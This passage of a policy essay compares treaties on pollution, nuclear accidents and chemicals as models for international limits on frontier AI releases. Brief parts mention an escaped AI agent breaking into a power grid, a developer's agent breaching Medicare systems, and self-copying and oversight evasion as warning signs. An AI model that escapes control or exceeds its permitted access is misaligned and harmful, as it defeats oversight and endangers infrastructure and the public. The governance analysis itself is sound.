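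The European Union has moved on its own towards liability without fault. Its revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product and applies to products sold from 9 December 2026. A person injured by a defective product doesn't have to prove carelessness, and if the manufacturer is outside the EU, they can sue its importer or representative instead. The directive sets no cap on compensation, but it doesn't cover purely financial losses, and it is unclear when a model that helps a criminal counts as defective.

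### When foreign claims make thresholds too strict

The table also shows that a developer that pays for all the damage will be stricter than is best for the world. It bears the full loss from a false negative but only half the loss from a false positive, because its users bear the rest. Reaching the global optimum requires these two shares to be equal, so the home state in the example, which gets 60% of the benefit, would reach it by paying for about 58% of the damage abroad.

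If developers capture only 2% of the value of their models, as Nordhaus estimated for innovations generally, they should also pay 2% of the damage. The payments of 1.44 in the example would then give a threshold of 1.4%, close to the optimum, and much heavier liability would do harm. But Nordhaus's figure is an average from before modern AI, and competition can make the developer's share much larger. Victims may deserve full compensation whatever that share is. A government could provide it without making developers too cautious by covering part of the cost from taxes.

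Conditions on market access can also make developers too cautious. If a group of countries with the earlier importer's threshold of 0.34% were large enough to impose it everywhere, developers would withhold a model with a 0.5% chance of danger. The world's expected loss would then be 0.995, compared with 0.495 if they released it. Most of the loss would fall on users and companies elsewhere, who have no vote in those countries.

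## Notification, consultation and shared testing

Unlike fines and lawsuits, which penalize wrong decisions, notification and consultation rules require a government to tell other countries about a danger, or hear their views, before it decides for itself. Treaties on construction projects, nuclear accidents and hazardous imports have included such rules for decades, and a few weaker versions now exist for AI.

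### The Espoo Convention

The Espoo Convention, a 1991 United Nations treaty, covers projects such as refineries, dams and nuclear power stations. If a project is likely to cause significant harm across a border, the home state must notify the neighbouring country no later than it informs its own public. If the neighbour chooses to take part, the home state sends it the environmental impact assessment, which must describe reasonable alternatives to the project. People in the neighbouring country can comment on the same terms as people at home. After the two governments consult, the home state decides, taking "due account" of what it has heard, and sends the neighbour its reasons.

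A country that isn't notified of a neighbour's project can ask a commission of experts whether it should have been. Romania did this when Ukraine dug a shipping canal through the Danube delta. The commission found in 2006 that significant harm was likely, and the treaty's members later cautioned Ukraine, but the canal stayed open. In 2019 the members found that Belarus hadn't properly justified its choice of site for a nuclear plant about 50 kilometres from Vilnius, the Lithuanian capital, but the plant started up the next year.

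Poland gave way over Turów, a coal mine that was draining groundwater from Czech villages, but only after consultation had failed. Czechia sued, and the European Union's top court ordered Poland to stop mining and fined it €500,000 for each day it continued. In 2022 Poland agreed to pay €45 million and finish an underground barrier.

The best-known disputes are those in which consultation failed, so they make the treaty look worse than it is. A company that expects questions from abroad may drop its worst design before anyone else sees it. Still, there is little good evidence that comments alone have stopped a project the home state strongly supported.

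Britain didn't notify its neighbours about the Hinkley Point C nuclear plant because it considered a severe accident too unlikely. The Espoo Convention's compliance committee decided in 2016 that Britain should have notified them, since significant harm from a major accident couldn't be excluded. OpenAI used nearly the same standard when it said it couldn't rule out that Astra was Critical. Under a rule like Espoo's, that statement would have required a notice.

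### Early warning after Chernobyl

The reactor at Chernobyl exploded early on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government announced the accident on the evening of 28 April, after a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. Five months later governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which the United States, China and Russia have joined.

The duty begins when an accident has released radioactive material, or is likely to, and the release could affect safety in another country. The home state must immediately tell the countries that may be affected what happened, where and when, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It must then send them information that helps predict the fallout, such as weather conditions and the amount released, and keep it up to date. Each member names a contact point, and the IAEA's is open day and night.

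The convention helps people abroad to protect themselves, though it doesn't affect the decision to run a reactor. In 1986 Poland had to rely on its own instruments. On 29 April it began handing out iodine to protect people's thyroids from radiation, and it reached more than 10 million children. Prompt notice from Moscow could have saved Poland most of the three days it lost.

But nobody can force a government to send the notice. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium, and no country reported an accident. A large group of scientists later traced the cloud to the southern Urals, probably to the Mayak nuclear complex. Russia denied being the source and suffered no penalty.

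Reporting a danger can also harm the country that reports it. South Africa quickly reported the Omicron variant of Covid-19 in November 2021, under a similar duty in the World Health Organization's rules, and dozens of countries restricted travel from southern Africa within days. If a government reports a dangerous model, the country's developers might likewise lose foreign customers.

### Consent to imports

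Under the Rotterdam Convention of 1998, a country can refuse hazardous chemicals before they arrive. Once countries in two regions have reported banning or severely restricting a chemical, experts review it and the members decide by consensus whether to list it. If they list it, each member has nine months to say whether it accepts imports, and exporting states must make their companies respect the answer. A country that refuses imports must also stop making the chemical for its own use, so it can't use the treaty to protect a local factory.

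The Cartagena Protocol of 2000 does something similar for living modified organisms, such as genetically modified seeds. The exporter must notify the importing country before the first shipment for planting, and the country then has 270 days to decide whether to allow it, based on a risk assessment. A missed deadline doesn't count as consent. The United States has never joined the protocol.

The Rotterdam Convention seems to have reduced shipments of hazardous chemicals from rich countries to poorer ones, according to a 2019 study by the economists Thaís Núñez-Rocha and Inmaculada Martínez-Zarzoso. But in 2018, companies in the European Union, which then included Britain, still gave notice of plans to export more than 81,000 tonnes of pesticides containing chemicals that the exporting governments knew were dangerous and had banned on their own farms. The consensus rule also lets a few countries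 keep a chemical off the list, as they have done with chrysotile asbestos since 2006.

Requiring an importing country's consent works better for pesticides, which customs officers can turn away, than for AI models, which attackers can still use from abroad. The country therefore also needs a say in whether a model is released.

### Ignorance and indifference

A home state may be too lenient because it underestimates the harm abroad or because it doesn't care about it. The pesticide exports suggest indifference, but a developer that doesn't know how old Kenya's hospital software is may simply underestimate the harm. Notices and consultations directly address only this lack of knowledge.

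In the earlier example, the home state had 5% of the harm and 60% of the benefit. Suppose it also believes that the harm abroad is only a quarter of its true size. Correcting the mistake has these effects:

| Weight the home state gives to foreigners | Threshold while it underestimates harm abroad | Threshold once it knows the truth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.8% | 10.8% |
| One-tenth | 8.1% | 4.3% |
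| One-half | 4.6% | 1.5% |
| Full | 3.4% | 1% |

Information is very valuable in every row except the first, where it has no value. Even a wholly selfish government would respond to news about harm at home, such as a warning that an attack on Kenyan banks would spread to American ones. An affected state that wants to persuade such a government should therefore emphasize the harm to that government's own country.

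Notifying other countries can narrow the gap between national and global thresholds even if it doesn't change anyone's mind. If early warning let other countries halve their losses, for example by installing security updates, the globally optimal threshold would rise from 1% to 1.9%, while the selfish home state's threshold would stay at 10.8%. The home state would still be too lenient, but this would do less damage.

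### The channel between Washington and Beijing

AI's closest equivalent to an early-notification treaty is a much vaguer agreement between the United States and China. In September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (War on the Rocks, 2026) reports that American officials there proposed a dialogue that would also handle notices of AI incidents affecting national security. Days later, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to hold regular talks on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for incidents.

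Trade negotiators are in charge of the talks between the United States and China. According to a May analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, they meet more regularly than other officials and were likely to steer the talks towards trade matters such as export controls. Their leading role makes the talks vulnerable to trade disputes. On 16 November the United States tightened its rules on remote access to advanced chips, and two Chinese ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump and Xi still met in Shenzhen three days later, and Xi called for more coordination on AI's safety risks.

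AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent said afterwards that the two presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement included this. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, in the Taiwanese newspaper UDN, gave 27 November as the date of the next round of talks. If the talks took place, neither government seems to have publicized the results much by early December.

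Nobody has publicly defined what counts as an incident. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor, Stephen Wu, who asks whether it means a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI or a market crash, and who would be at each end of the line. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that public statements don't explain what either side should do after an alert. Bessent has spoken of swift notice of a "serious" incident involving either country's models. But if the country that caused the incident judges whether it is serious, it can give foreign harm less weight than domestic harm, as it does when it sets a threshold. OpenAI's agent took no patient records from Medicare, so an American official could have decided in good faith that the breach wasn't serious.

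The usual precedent is the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up in 1987. In *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, Al-Sayed (2026) thinks AI could follow this model if the two governments avoid its limitations. The centres handle routine messages, such as notices of missile launches, so their staff get practice before a crisis. The United States and China have less practice of this kind. In February 2023, after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

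War on the Rocks treats the AI channel as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that makes rivals less likely to misread each other but has no means of verification or enforcement. The channel could be very valuable if an escaped American AI agent broke into a Chinese power grid and Beijing mistook the intrusion for a deliberate attack. It would do little for capability thresholds, because governments would be notified of an incident only after the decision that led to it.

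The talks could come closer to addressing thresholds. Bessent expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, though EconoTimes notes that China's public summary didn't list this. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri suggests that the talks should next cover what developers must do before releasing a system. Even then, countries with no frontier developer would be absent. According to Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026), China's foreign ministry has said it is willing to keep talking to the United States but wants the main channel for governing AI to be the United Nations, where countries such as Kenya have a seat.

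### Joint tests and scientific reports

Kenya also belongs to a network of government AI institutes that began in November 2024. The other founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. The network has been called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science since December 2025. In a joint exercise, institutes run the same tests on the same model and compare results, which shows how much a score depends on the language, the settings or the person grading the answers. One exercise in 2025 tested AI agents, and Britain's institute led the part on cyberattacks.

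The exercises have mostly used models that are already public, so they improve the tests but don't determine whether anyone should release a new model. Better tests are still useful, because in the earlier example of test scores, a more accurate test cut the damage from a selfishly set threshold by more than half.

Governments have sometimes tested models together before release. In late 2024 the American and British institutes tested a version of Claude and OpenAI's o1. In 2025 the American institute found two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take control of a user's session, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. This is good evidence that outside tests change safeguards, but there is no publicly known case of another country's test result changing a designation.

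Scientific assessments reach more governments but contain less detail about any one model. The *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio chairs, is a public summary of published research. The United Nations set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity and write a yearly report that may inform policy but not prescribe it. Only the United States and Paraguay voted against their appointment in February 2026.

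The panel can't make a developer hand over unpublished results, and a yearly report is too slow for decisions about a particular release. But the panel could estimate how harm from AI is distributed among countries. An estimate from a panel appointed by other governments would probably not persuade the US government, but it would give affected states a better basis for their arguments than analogies.

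### A model near a cyber threshold

Suppose that on 1 March a developer in San Francisco finds that an unreleased model may be close to its highest cyber threshold, and that it plans a release on 1 May. Under the rules of early December 2026, this is roughly who would hear about it:

| Who | How the news would arrive | When |
|---|---|---|
| US federal government | Voluntary testing | When the developer chooses, probably before release |
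| California | Regular summaries of risks from internal use | Normally within three months, so perhaps after release |
| European Commission | A notice about training compute, then a report on the model's risks | Within two weeks of meeting the compute limit; the details by the release in Europe |
| Britain | Voluntary testing by its institute | Probably before release |
| China | The incident channel | Probably never, unless something goes wrong |
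| Australia | No duty yet; the planned law concerns incidents | From the press |
| Kenya | No arrangement | From the press |

The American government can't warn anyone about a model it doesn't know about. According to Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, no federal law requires developers to report dangerous capabilities or safety incidents, and the accord that six companies signed at the White House in September neither requires them to notify regulators nor sets deadlines. The situation is not obviously better if the developer is Chinese. Delo reports that the Chinese government has wide powers over companies, but oversight is split among several agencies and many of the best experts work at institutes that can't demand access to models. Officials have nonetheless visited Chinese laboratories to discuss limits on releasing the most advanced models.

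Companies can do more than the rules require. OpenAI announced its doubts about Astra publicly, so officials in Kenya could read about them on the same day as officials in Washington, almost four weeks before the rollout. But a public statement doesn't give hospitals instructions, and the next developer may not make one.

The older treaties would treat the model differently. A rule like Espoo's would entitle Kenya to be notified no later than the American public, and then to receive the risk assessment and comment on it. A rule like the nuclear convention's would probably require nothing on 1 March, because no accident would have happened or be likely yet. A prior-consent rule would let Kenya refuse the model for its own market, but only after somebody had classified it as hazardous.

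A sensible rule for AI could combine the first two. When a developer can't rule out a dangerous capability, the home state would send a short notice stating when the release might come and what kinds of systems are at risk. After the designation, it would send the assessment and invite comments. It would warn of any break-in immediately. Kenya's health ministry could use the two months to update its most exposed hospitals, and could tell the developer how many it could not update in time.

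### Secrets and favourites

A careless notice could help attackers. If it names a particular browser that the model breaks out of, criminals will know where to look for the flaw. Software researchers usually tell the maker about a flaw first and publish later, often after 90 days. A notice to governments could similarly leave out the method and list only the updates that people should install.

Some governments also develop or carry out cyberattacks, though. The US government, for example, developed the hacking tool later used in the WannaCry attack. Since 2021, China has required companies to report software flaws to the government within 48 hours, and Western analysts suspect that its intelligence services exploit those flaws. Details of specific flaws should therefore go to the people who can fix them, and foreign ministries should get only the general warning.

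Even a general warning reveals to rivals how capable the model is. In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, knowing rivals' capabilities led teams to take greater risks, so news of an American breakthrough might make a Chinese developer hurry. News that a developer has paused might have the opposite effect. This is a reason to be careful about early notices to Beijing. It hardly applies to Nairobi, although a warning sent to 190 governments won't stay secret for long.

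Developers also worry about revealing commercial secrets to rivals, such as when a model is coming and how it works. The Cartagena Protocol has a good compromise. Companies can keep business information confidential, but not the general description of a modified organism, the summary of its risk assessment or the plans for an emergency. An AI developer could likewise protect its training methods while sharing what its model can do and how the company would respond to misuse. Developers already publish much of this in safety frameworks and system cards, so it is harder to argue that sharing it would cause serious commercial harm.

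The complaint that access favours allies is fair. American and British officials have tested models before release, and most of the network's other members are rich. Sharing among allies isn't always selfish, since an institute needs skilled staff and secure computers to test an unreleased model, and few countries have both. Delo puts the budget of the main American testing centre at only $15 million a year, compared with nearly $90 million for Britain's. But testers look first for the dangers that worry their own governments, so a British team will probably test whether a model can help attack British banks before it tests whether the model can help run scams in Swahili.

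Countries without their own testers could ask the network to run tests for them. Kenya, for example, could request Swahili fraud tests on each new model and receive only the score, which would reveal almost nothing about how the model works. General warnings could go through one international office, as nuclear notices can go through the IAEA, so that a developer or its government couldn't quietly leave a country out.

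## Agreed thresholds, certification and enforcement

Warnings and shared tests leave the final decision with the home state. Governments can go further and agree on the threshold itself, with penalties for a country that ignores it. They have made such agreements about acid rain in Europe and about chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and both have had decades to produce results.

### Limits based on the land that receives the pollution

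By the 1970s, acid rain was killing fish in the lakes of southern Norway and Sweden. Most of the acid came from sulphur that power stations and factories in other countries had released. In 1979, governments in Europe and North America signed the Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution, and a 1985 protocol called for each member to cut its sulphur emissions by 30% from their 1980 level. A uniform percentage is easy to negotiate, but it doesn't account for where the pollution lands, and acid does more harm on the thin soil over Norwegian granite than on chalky soil, which neutralises it.

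A new protocol in 1994 used critical loads instead. A critical load is the most pollution an ecosystem can receive without significant damage, as far as scientists can tell. Countries mapped the critical loads of their own forests and lakes, and a joint monitoring programme estimated how much of each country's sulphur landed in each of the others. Researchers near Vienna then used a computer model to find the cheapest combination of national cuts that would close about 60% of the gap between actual pollution and the critical loads.

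The resulting targets varied widely. Britain agreed to an 80% cut by 2010, while Greece could emit more than it had in 1980. Damage in Norway raised Britain's target whether or not the British government cared about that damage. A critical load resembles the fixed limit on harm abroad in the earlier legal example, because it depends on what the victims can bear, regardless of how valuable the activity is. Governments took costs into account when they agreed to close only part of the gap.

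European sulphur emissions fell by about 80% between 1990 and the early 2010s. The share of sensitive land and water receiving more acid than its critical load fell from about 43% in 1980 to 7% in 2010. The members did much worse on nitrogen, a lot of which comes from farms. More than 60% of ecosystems were still over their critical load for nitrogen in 2010.

The treaty may have contributed little to the fall in sulphur emissions. The economists Arild Aakvik and Sigve Tjøtta compared countries' emissions before and after the two sulphur protocols and in 2011 reported no significant effect. Eastern European industry had collapsed, and western power companies were switching from coal to gas. Britain refused the 30% cut in 1985 but accepted a much larger one in 1994, when gas had made it cheap. A country that missed its target lost little except its reputation, so governments had a reason to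 promise mainly what they expected to do anyway.

Something like a critical load could be useful for AI. Each country could estimate how many of its hospitals could work for a week without computers, and a developer would have to keep the expected disruption below that level. However, nobody can yet measure how much of the danger from a Californian model falls on Kenya, in the way that scientists could measure how much British sulphur landed in Norway.

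### Trade measures and payments in the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited CFCs, ozone-destroying chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans, and gave countries strong reasons to join. From 1990, members had to stop buying CFCs from countries outside the treaty, and they later stopped buying products that contained them. Poorer members got ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, money from a fund that richer members paid for. China and India joined only after governments had agreed on the fund. Every member of the United Nations now belongs to the protocol, and the world has stopped using about 99% of the chemicals it controls.

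The Montreal Protocol was an easy case in one respect, because the main producers had a lot to lose from ozone depletion. The American government estimated in 1988 that cutting CFCs would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it more than $1 trillion in benefits, even if it acted alone. In other words, h was large enough to make even a selfish government strict. The trade measures and payments mattered more for countries that hadn't concluded that strict limits were in their own interest.

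The Montreal Protocol's voting rule would be useful for AI. Members can tighten the limits on chemicals the protocol already covers by a two-thirds vote, if the vote includes a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. The new limit then binds every member, including those that voted against it, and no parliament has to ratify it.

Members report their own production, but outsiders can check the reports against atmospheric measurements. In 2018 scientists announced that emissions of one CFC had been rising since about 2012, although countries reported almost no production. Another group traced at least around half of the rise to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down on illegal factories, and by 2019 emissions had fallen sharply. The rise took about six years to discover, even though instruments can detect the gas on the other side of the world.

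### Why ambitious treaties attract few members

There is no world government to enforce treaties, so a treaty lasts only if each member prefers staying in to leaving. Barrett (1994) found in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* that treaties meeting this condition often achieve little.

Suppose that ten identical countries each have a frontier developer. A country loses 5 by being strict, and each lenient country does 2 of harm to every one of the ten, including itself. The world gains 15 whenever a country becomes strict, but a country acting alone would lose 5 to avoid 2 of harm to itself. Suppose also that treaty members do whatever is best for them as a group. A treaty of two would do nothing, because each member that became strict would lose 5 and spare the pair only 4. In a treaty of three, each strict member spares the group 6, so all three become strict. None of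 them wants to leave, because the other two would then return to leniency. A fourth country prefers to stay out, because the three will be strict anyway and it would lose 5 by joining to avoid 2.

If strictness is more expensive, more countries join, but there is less to gain:

| Cost of being strict | Countries that join | World's gain from the treaty | World's gain if all ten joined |
|---|---|---|---|
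| 5 | 3 | 45 | 150 |
| 11 | 6 | 54 | 90 |
| 17 | 9 | 27 | 30 |

So nearly every country joins a treaty when it hardly matters, but few join when it matters a lot. Barrett's *A Theory of International Co-operation* finds that three countries are too many to sustain full cooperation on some problems, while 200 can sustain it on others. But all the world's countries can do so only when the total gains are small.

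Existing treaties show a similar trade-off. FAO's *International environmental agreements reconsidered* describes a regional agreement on plant pests whose committee, with one vote per country, can recommend import measures that members must do their best to apply. The worldwide convention on the same subject had 81 members but was weaker.

Trade restrictions can give countries a reason to join. Suppose members refuse to buy from outsiders, and each member's refusal lowers an outsider's payoff by 0.5. If nine of the ten countries are members, the last one would lose 4.5 by staying out, more than the 3 it gains from leniency, so it joins. If only three are members, an outsider loses 1.5 and nobody else joins. The treaty needs seven members before the rest want to join. The negotiators of the Montreal Protocol dealt with this problem by having it take effect only after at least 11 countries,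 with two-thirds of the world's CFC use, had ratified it.

Payments can also persuade a reluctant country. In the two-state game where each developer state bore only 1 of every 20 units of harm, the other countries could together pay each developer state 5, more than it would lose by being strict, and still be 26 better off. But under the Montreal Protocol rich countries paid poor ones, whereas these payments would go mostly to the United States and China, which would be hard to justify in poorer countries such as Kenya.

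Compensating countries with technology is easier to imagine, at least for those that might build frontier models later. *Weapons of Mass Disruption* (Chesterman, 2021) describes how the IAEA grew out of a bargain that let countries share in nuclear technology if they used it only for peaceful purposes, and proposes a similar agency for AI. The Soviet Union had rejected an earlier American, British and Canadian plan to give an international body control of everything from uranium mines to power stations.

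Because few countries have frontier developers, a treaty on AI might not need many members. VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* uses an extension of Barrett's model to argue similarly that it would help to negotiate on climate change only among the twenty or so largest emitters. A treaty between two or three AI powers would be easier to sustain than one among 193 countries, but it could leave out nearly everyone the models might harm.

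### The Seoul pledge

The closest governments have come to a common threshold is a pledge they failed to carry out. In Seoul on 22 May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union set out a plan to identify thresholds at which the risks from frontier models would be severe without safeguards, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). They hoped to have proposals before the next summit, in France. The signatories included Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, India and Indonesia. China attended the ministers' meetings but did not join them in signing, according to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024).

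The statement was fairly specific about biological and chemical weapons and about models that evade human oversight. It named two warning signs: a model giving meaningful help to non-state groups that want such weapons, and a model being able to copy itself without permission. It didn't list cyberattacks, the field in which, two years later, a company first designated a model at its highest level.

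The main declaration of the French summit in February 2025 contained no thresholds, and the United States and Britain declined to sign it. The ministers had set no voting rule, named no body to finish the work, and agreed on no consequence if it went unfinished. China's absence also gave the others a reason to wait. The pledge still had some value, because it showed that governments as different as Kenya's and America's could agree on what to worry about.

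### Red lines

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a public appeal from September 2025, asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on prohibitions with "robust enforcement mechanisms". Its supporters include 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award, OpenAI's chief scientist, and the Chinese developer Z.ai. A red line can forbid a use, such as letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons, or a behaviour, such as the uncontrolled release of an agent that can disrupt critical infrastructure. The organisers offer these only as examples and leave diplomats and scientists to choose the red lines and decide how to enforce them.

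By early December 2026, governments were about to miss the deadline. In September, the United Nations' human rights chief, Volker Türk, had asked for agreed red lines (Stanciuc, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, 2026). That month, President Trump told the General Assembly that his country rejected any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI (Global Times, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026). At the Security Council, Anthropic's chief executive asked for common testing standards and a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, while the American representative opposed a global regulator (Hürriyet Daily News, *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules*, 2026). In late November, the UN's secretary-general, António Guterres, who leaves office at the end of December, set a new target of an inclusive framework for managing AI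 risks within a year (Euronews, *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year*, 2026).

Talks on autonomous weapons, one of the suggested red lines, show how slow international agreement can be. Countries have discussed these weapons at the UN since 2014. In November 2026 they agreed to spend two more years working out the elements of a possible accord, without promising binding rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Campaigners blamed Russia and the United States. Limits on commercial models may be easier to negotiate, since no army has to give up a weapon, but the same governments would have to agree.

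An agreed red line defines which ability is too dangerous, but not how sure a government must be that a model has that ability before withholding it. In the earlier example, the home state and the importing country could sign the same red line on cyberattacks, yet the home state would still clear a model with a 5% chance of crossing it, while the importer would want a model withheld at 0.34%. To close the gap, a treaty must also address this decision threshold, for instance by requiring safeguards whenever a developer can't rule the ability out.

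### Compute bands

A limit on training compute avoids arguments about probability, because engineers can count operations. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026) reports that South Korean rules, a Chinese standards framework and a draft American bill all use reference points near 10<sup>26</sup> operations. It also describes an international band of 10<sup>26</sup> to 10<sup>27</sup> operations proposed by the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank. A model would count as frontier if its training compute reached the band and it showed abilities well beyond the previous state of the art. The European Union's limit of 10<sup>25</sup> is a tenth of the band's lower end.

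Experts disagree about whether such a limit should rise or fall over time. Belfield expects it to rise, so that it keeps covering only a few of the largest models. But developers learn to get the same performance from less compute. Researchers at the institute Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of language performance was halving about every eight months. At that rate, an ability that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations today would take 10<sup>25</sup> in a little over two years. It makes sense to raise the limit if the aim is to find new dangers, but to lower it if the aim is to keep old ones under control.

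The capability half of the test has a similar weakness. If a model must be well beyond the state of the art to qualify, a cheap copy of last year's most dangerous model is left out, although it may be just as useful to a criminal. A fixed list of dangerous abilities would cover the copy. Koessler and colleagues suggested using compute in general as a trigger for testing, and the band would work better in that role than as a complete definition of the models that need safeguards.

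### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) sets out the most detailed plan for enforcement. It proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. Each country would license its own developers, and the organisation would check that the country's laws met a common minimum standard and that its regulator could enforce them. One version of the plan would require a licence for any model trained with more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations, for companies that train such models, and for data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips.

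Members would refuse to import AI products from uncertified countries, as well as other goods made using uncertified AI. They could also refuse to sell those countries advanced chips. In the stronger form of the plan, a country must write these refusals into its law to be certified. Penalties for a defector would then be automatic unless governments acted together to stop them. Trager and colleagues admit that the arrangement could unravel if a few large markets left.

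The plan is modelled on civil aviation, shipping and the fight against money laundering. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes how organisations in these fields monitor whether countries adopt good rules and sometimes whether they enforce them. The Financial Action Task Force, for example, publishes lists of countries with weak controls on money laundering. It can't fine anyone, but foreign banks become wary of customers from listed countries.

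| Arrangement | Who sets the level | Who votes | How others check | What a defector loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European air-pollution convention | Governments, guided by critical loads | Each state accepts its own target | National reports, joint monitoring | Mainly reputation |
| Montreal Protocol | Its members, with scientific advice | Two-thirds, with a majority of both rich and poor countries | National reports, measurements of the air | Trade in the chemicals, and funding if eligible |
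| Seoul pledge | Nobody yet | No voting rule | No checks | Nothing |
| Red lines | Future negotiators | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled |
| Compute band | Each government, near a common figure | No international vote | Each government's own checks | No international penalty |
| Trager and colleagues | A new international organisation | Open: reserved seats, weighted votes or consensus | Audits of each country's laws and regulator | Export markets, perhaps chips |
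| Belfield | National regulators, harmonised through an international agency | Not settled | Monitoring by the agency, perhaps data-centre inspections | Imports of advanced chips |

Denying chips would hurt a country such as the United Arab Emirates, which has a developer but buys its advanced chips abroad, but it would hardly threaten the United States, whose companies design most of these chips. American developers would suffer more from losing foreign customers, who may supply about half of their revenue. However, those customers would have to give up the best models, and their governments could expect retaliation. The plan therefore needs the United States as a founding member, yet a home state that gets more of the benefit than of the harm has a selfish reason not to join.

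Trager and colleagues cite a 2022 review by Steven Hoffman and others for the claim that treaties with a trade component are much more likely to work. The review's findings, as reported in *Ethical and Practical Considerations for an Agreement to Ensure Equitable Vaccine Access*, are a little less encouraging: treaties mostly fell short of their aims except in trade and finance, and enforcement was the feature most likely to improve the others. Countries want the lower tariffs that a trade treaty gives them, and may be less keen to join a treaty that threatens to block their exports. The Montreal Protocol is better evidence for the plan, though it is a single case.

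Certification also has to measure how much risk a country accepts. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) grades countries partly on their rules for AI agents. To reach the top tier for agents, a country needs rules, limits on permissions, oversight, traceability and some regulatory action. An auditor can find most of this in documents. But a country could have all of it and still approve every model that has a 5% chance of being dangerous.

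### The grounding of the 737 MAX

Aviation, which has a long history of international oversight, shows how countries come to rely on a manufacturer's home regulator and how they can overrule it. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, approved Boeing's 737 MAX in 2017 after delegating much of the work to Boeing employees. Regulators elsewhere largely accepted its approval. A system on the plane could push the nose down based on a reading from a single sensor. In October 2018, a faulty reading triggered the system on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and all 189 people on board died.

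That December the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency had told airlines how pilots should respond, and it and other countries let the plane keep flying while Boeing changed the software. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed, killing 157 people. China grounded the plane the next day, and Singapore, Australia, Britain and the European Union followed on 12 March. That evening the FAA still saw no basis for a grounding. The United States grounded the plane on 13 March, after nearly every other country had done so.

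Eight of the 346 people killed, or about 2%, were American. Americans had more at stake than that figure suggests, because US airlines flew 74 of the 387 planes in service, or 19%. The case is consistent with a home regulator that gives too little weight to foreigners, but it is equally consistent with one that trusts its manufacturer too much, since the FAA was letting Americans fly on the plane too.

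The importing countries no longer relied on the FAA alone when it cleared the repaired plane in November 2020. European regulators finished their own review before clearing it in January 2021, and Chinese airlines didn't resume passenger flights with it until January 2023. China was in a trade dispute with the United States for much of that time, so safety may not have been the only reason for the delay. Countries that can overrule a home regulator could misuse that power for reasons unrelated to safety.

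An audit of the United States as a jurisdiction would probably not have prevented the crashes, because the country had good aviation laws and a regulator with one of the best reputations in the world. The error was in a decision about one product. For AI, importing countries would likewise need some power to examine individual models, at least when the home regulator's evidence is thin. Trager and colleagues leave room for this by letting countries run their own checks alongside the international ones, as the FAA does when it assesses foreign regulators.

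Grounding worked because a plane that can't enter a country's airspace can't crash there, and because so many large markets acted within two days. A country that bans an AI model keeps out only part of the harm. Two similar crashes in five months also gave regulators a clear signal. A dangerous model may cause no visible harm until it causes a great deal, so if countries that import AI wait for an event like the Ethiopian crash before they act, that event may be a pandemic.

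### Checking whether countries comply

An AI treaty has nothing like the instruments that detected the illegal CFCs, but large training runs are hard to hide. Belfield describes a proposal to send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip busy with a secret training run would fail to answer in time. The auditor would learn whether the chip was in use, but not what it was calculating. This could help enforce a compute limit, but not a limit on abilities, because inspectors can judge those only by testing the model.

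Foreign testing raises fears of spying, because inspectors who understand a model well enough to judge its safety may also learn how to copy it. Trager and colleagues would therefore have leading companies inspected by their own governments. That protects secrets, but the home state, which has the strongest reason to be lenient, then produces most of the evidence about its own compliance.

Nobody can observe a regulator's decision threshold directly, but auditors could look for signs of it across many decisions. In the earlier example of test scores, a regulator with the globally optimal cut-off would designate about 62% of models, and one with the home state's cut-off about 22%. Out of 20 similar models, the first would designate about 12 and the second about 4. Real models may be more or less dangerous than those in the example, so a low number alone is weak evidence that a regulator is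 using the home state's cut-off. A better check would be to give several countries' regulators the same anonymous test results and compare their decisions.

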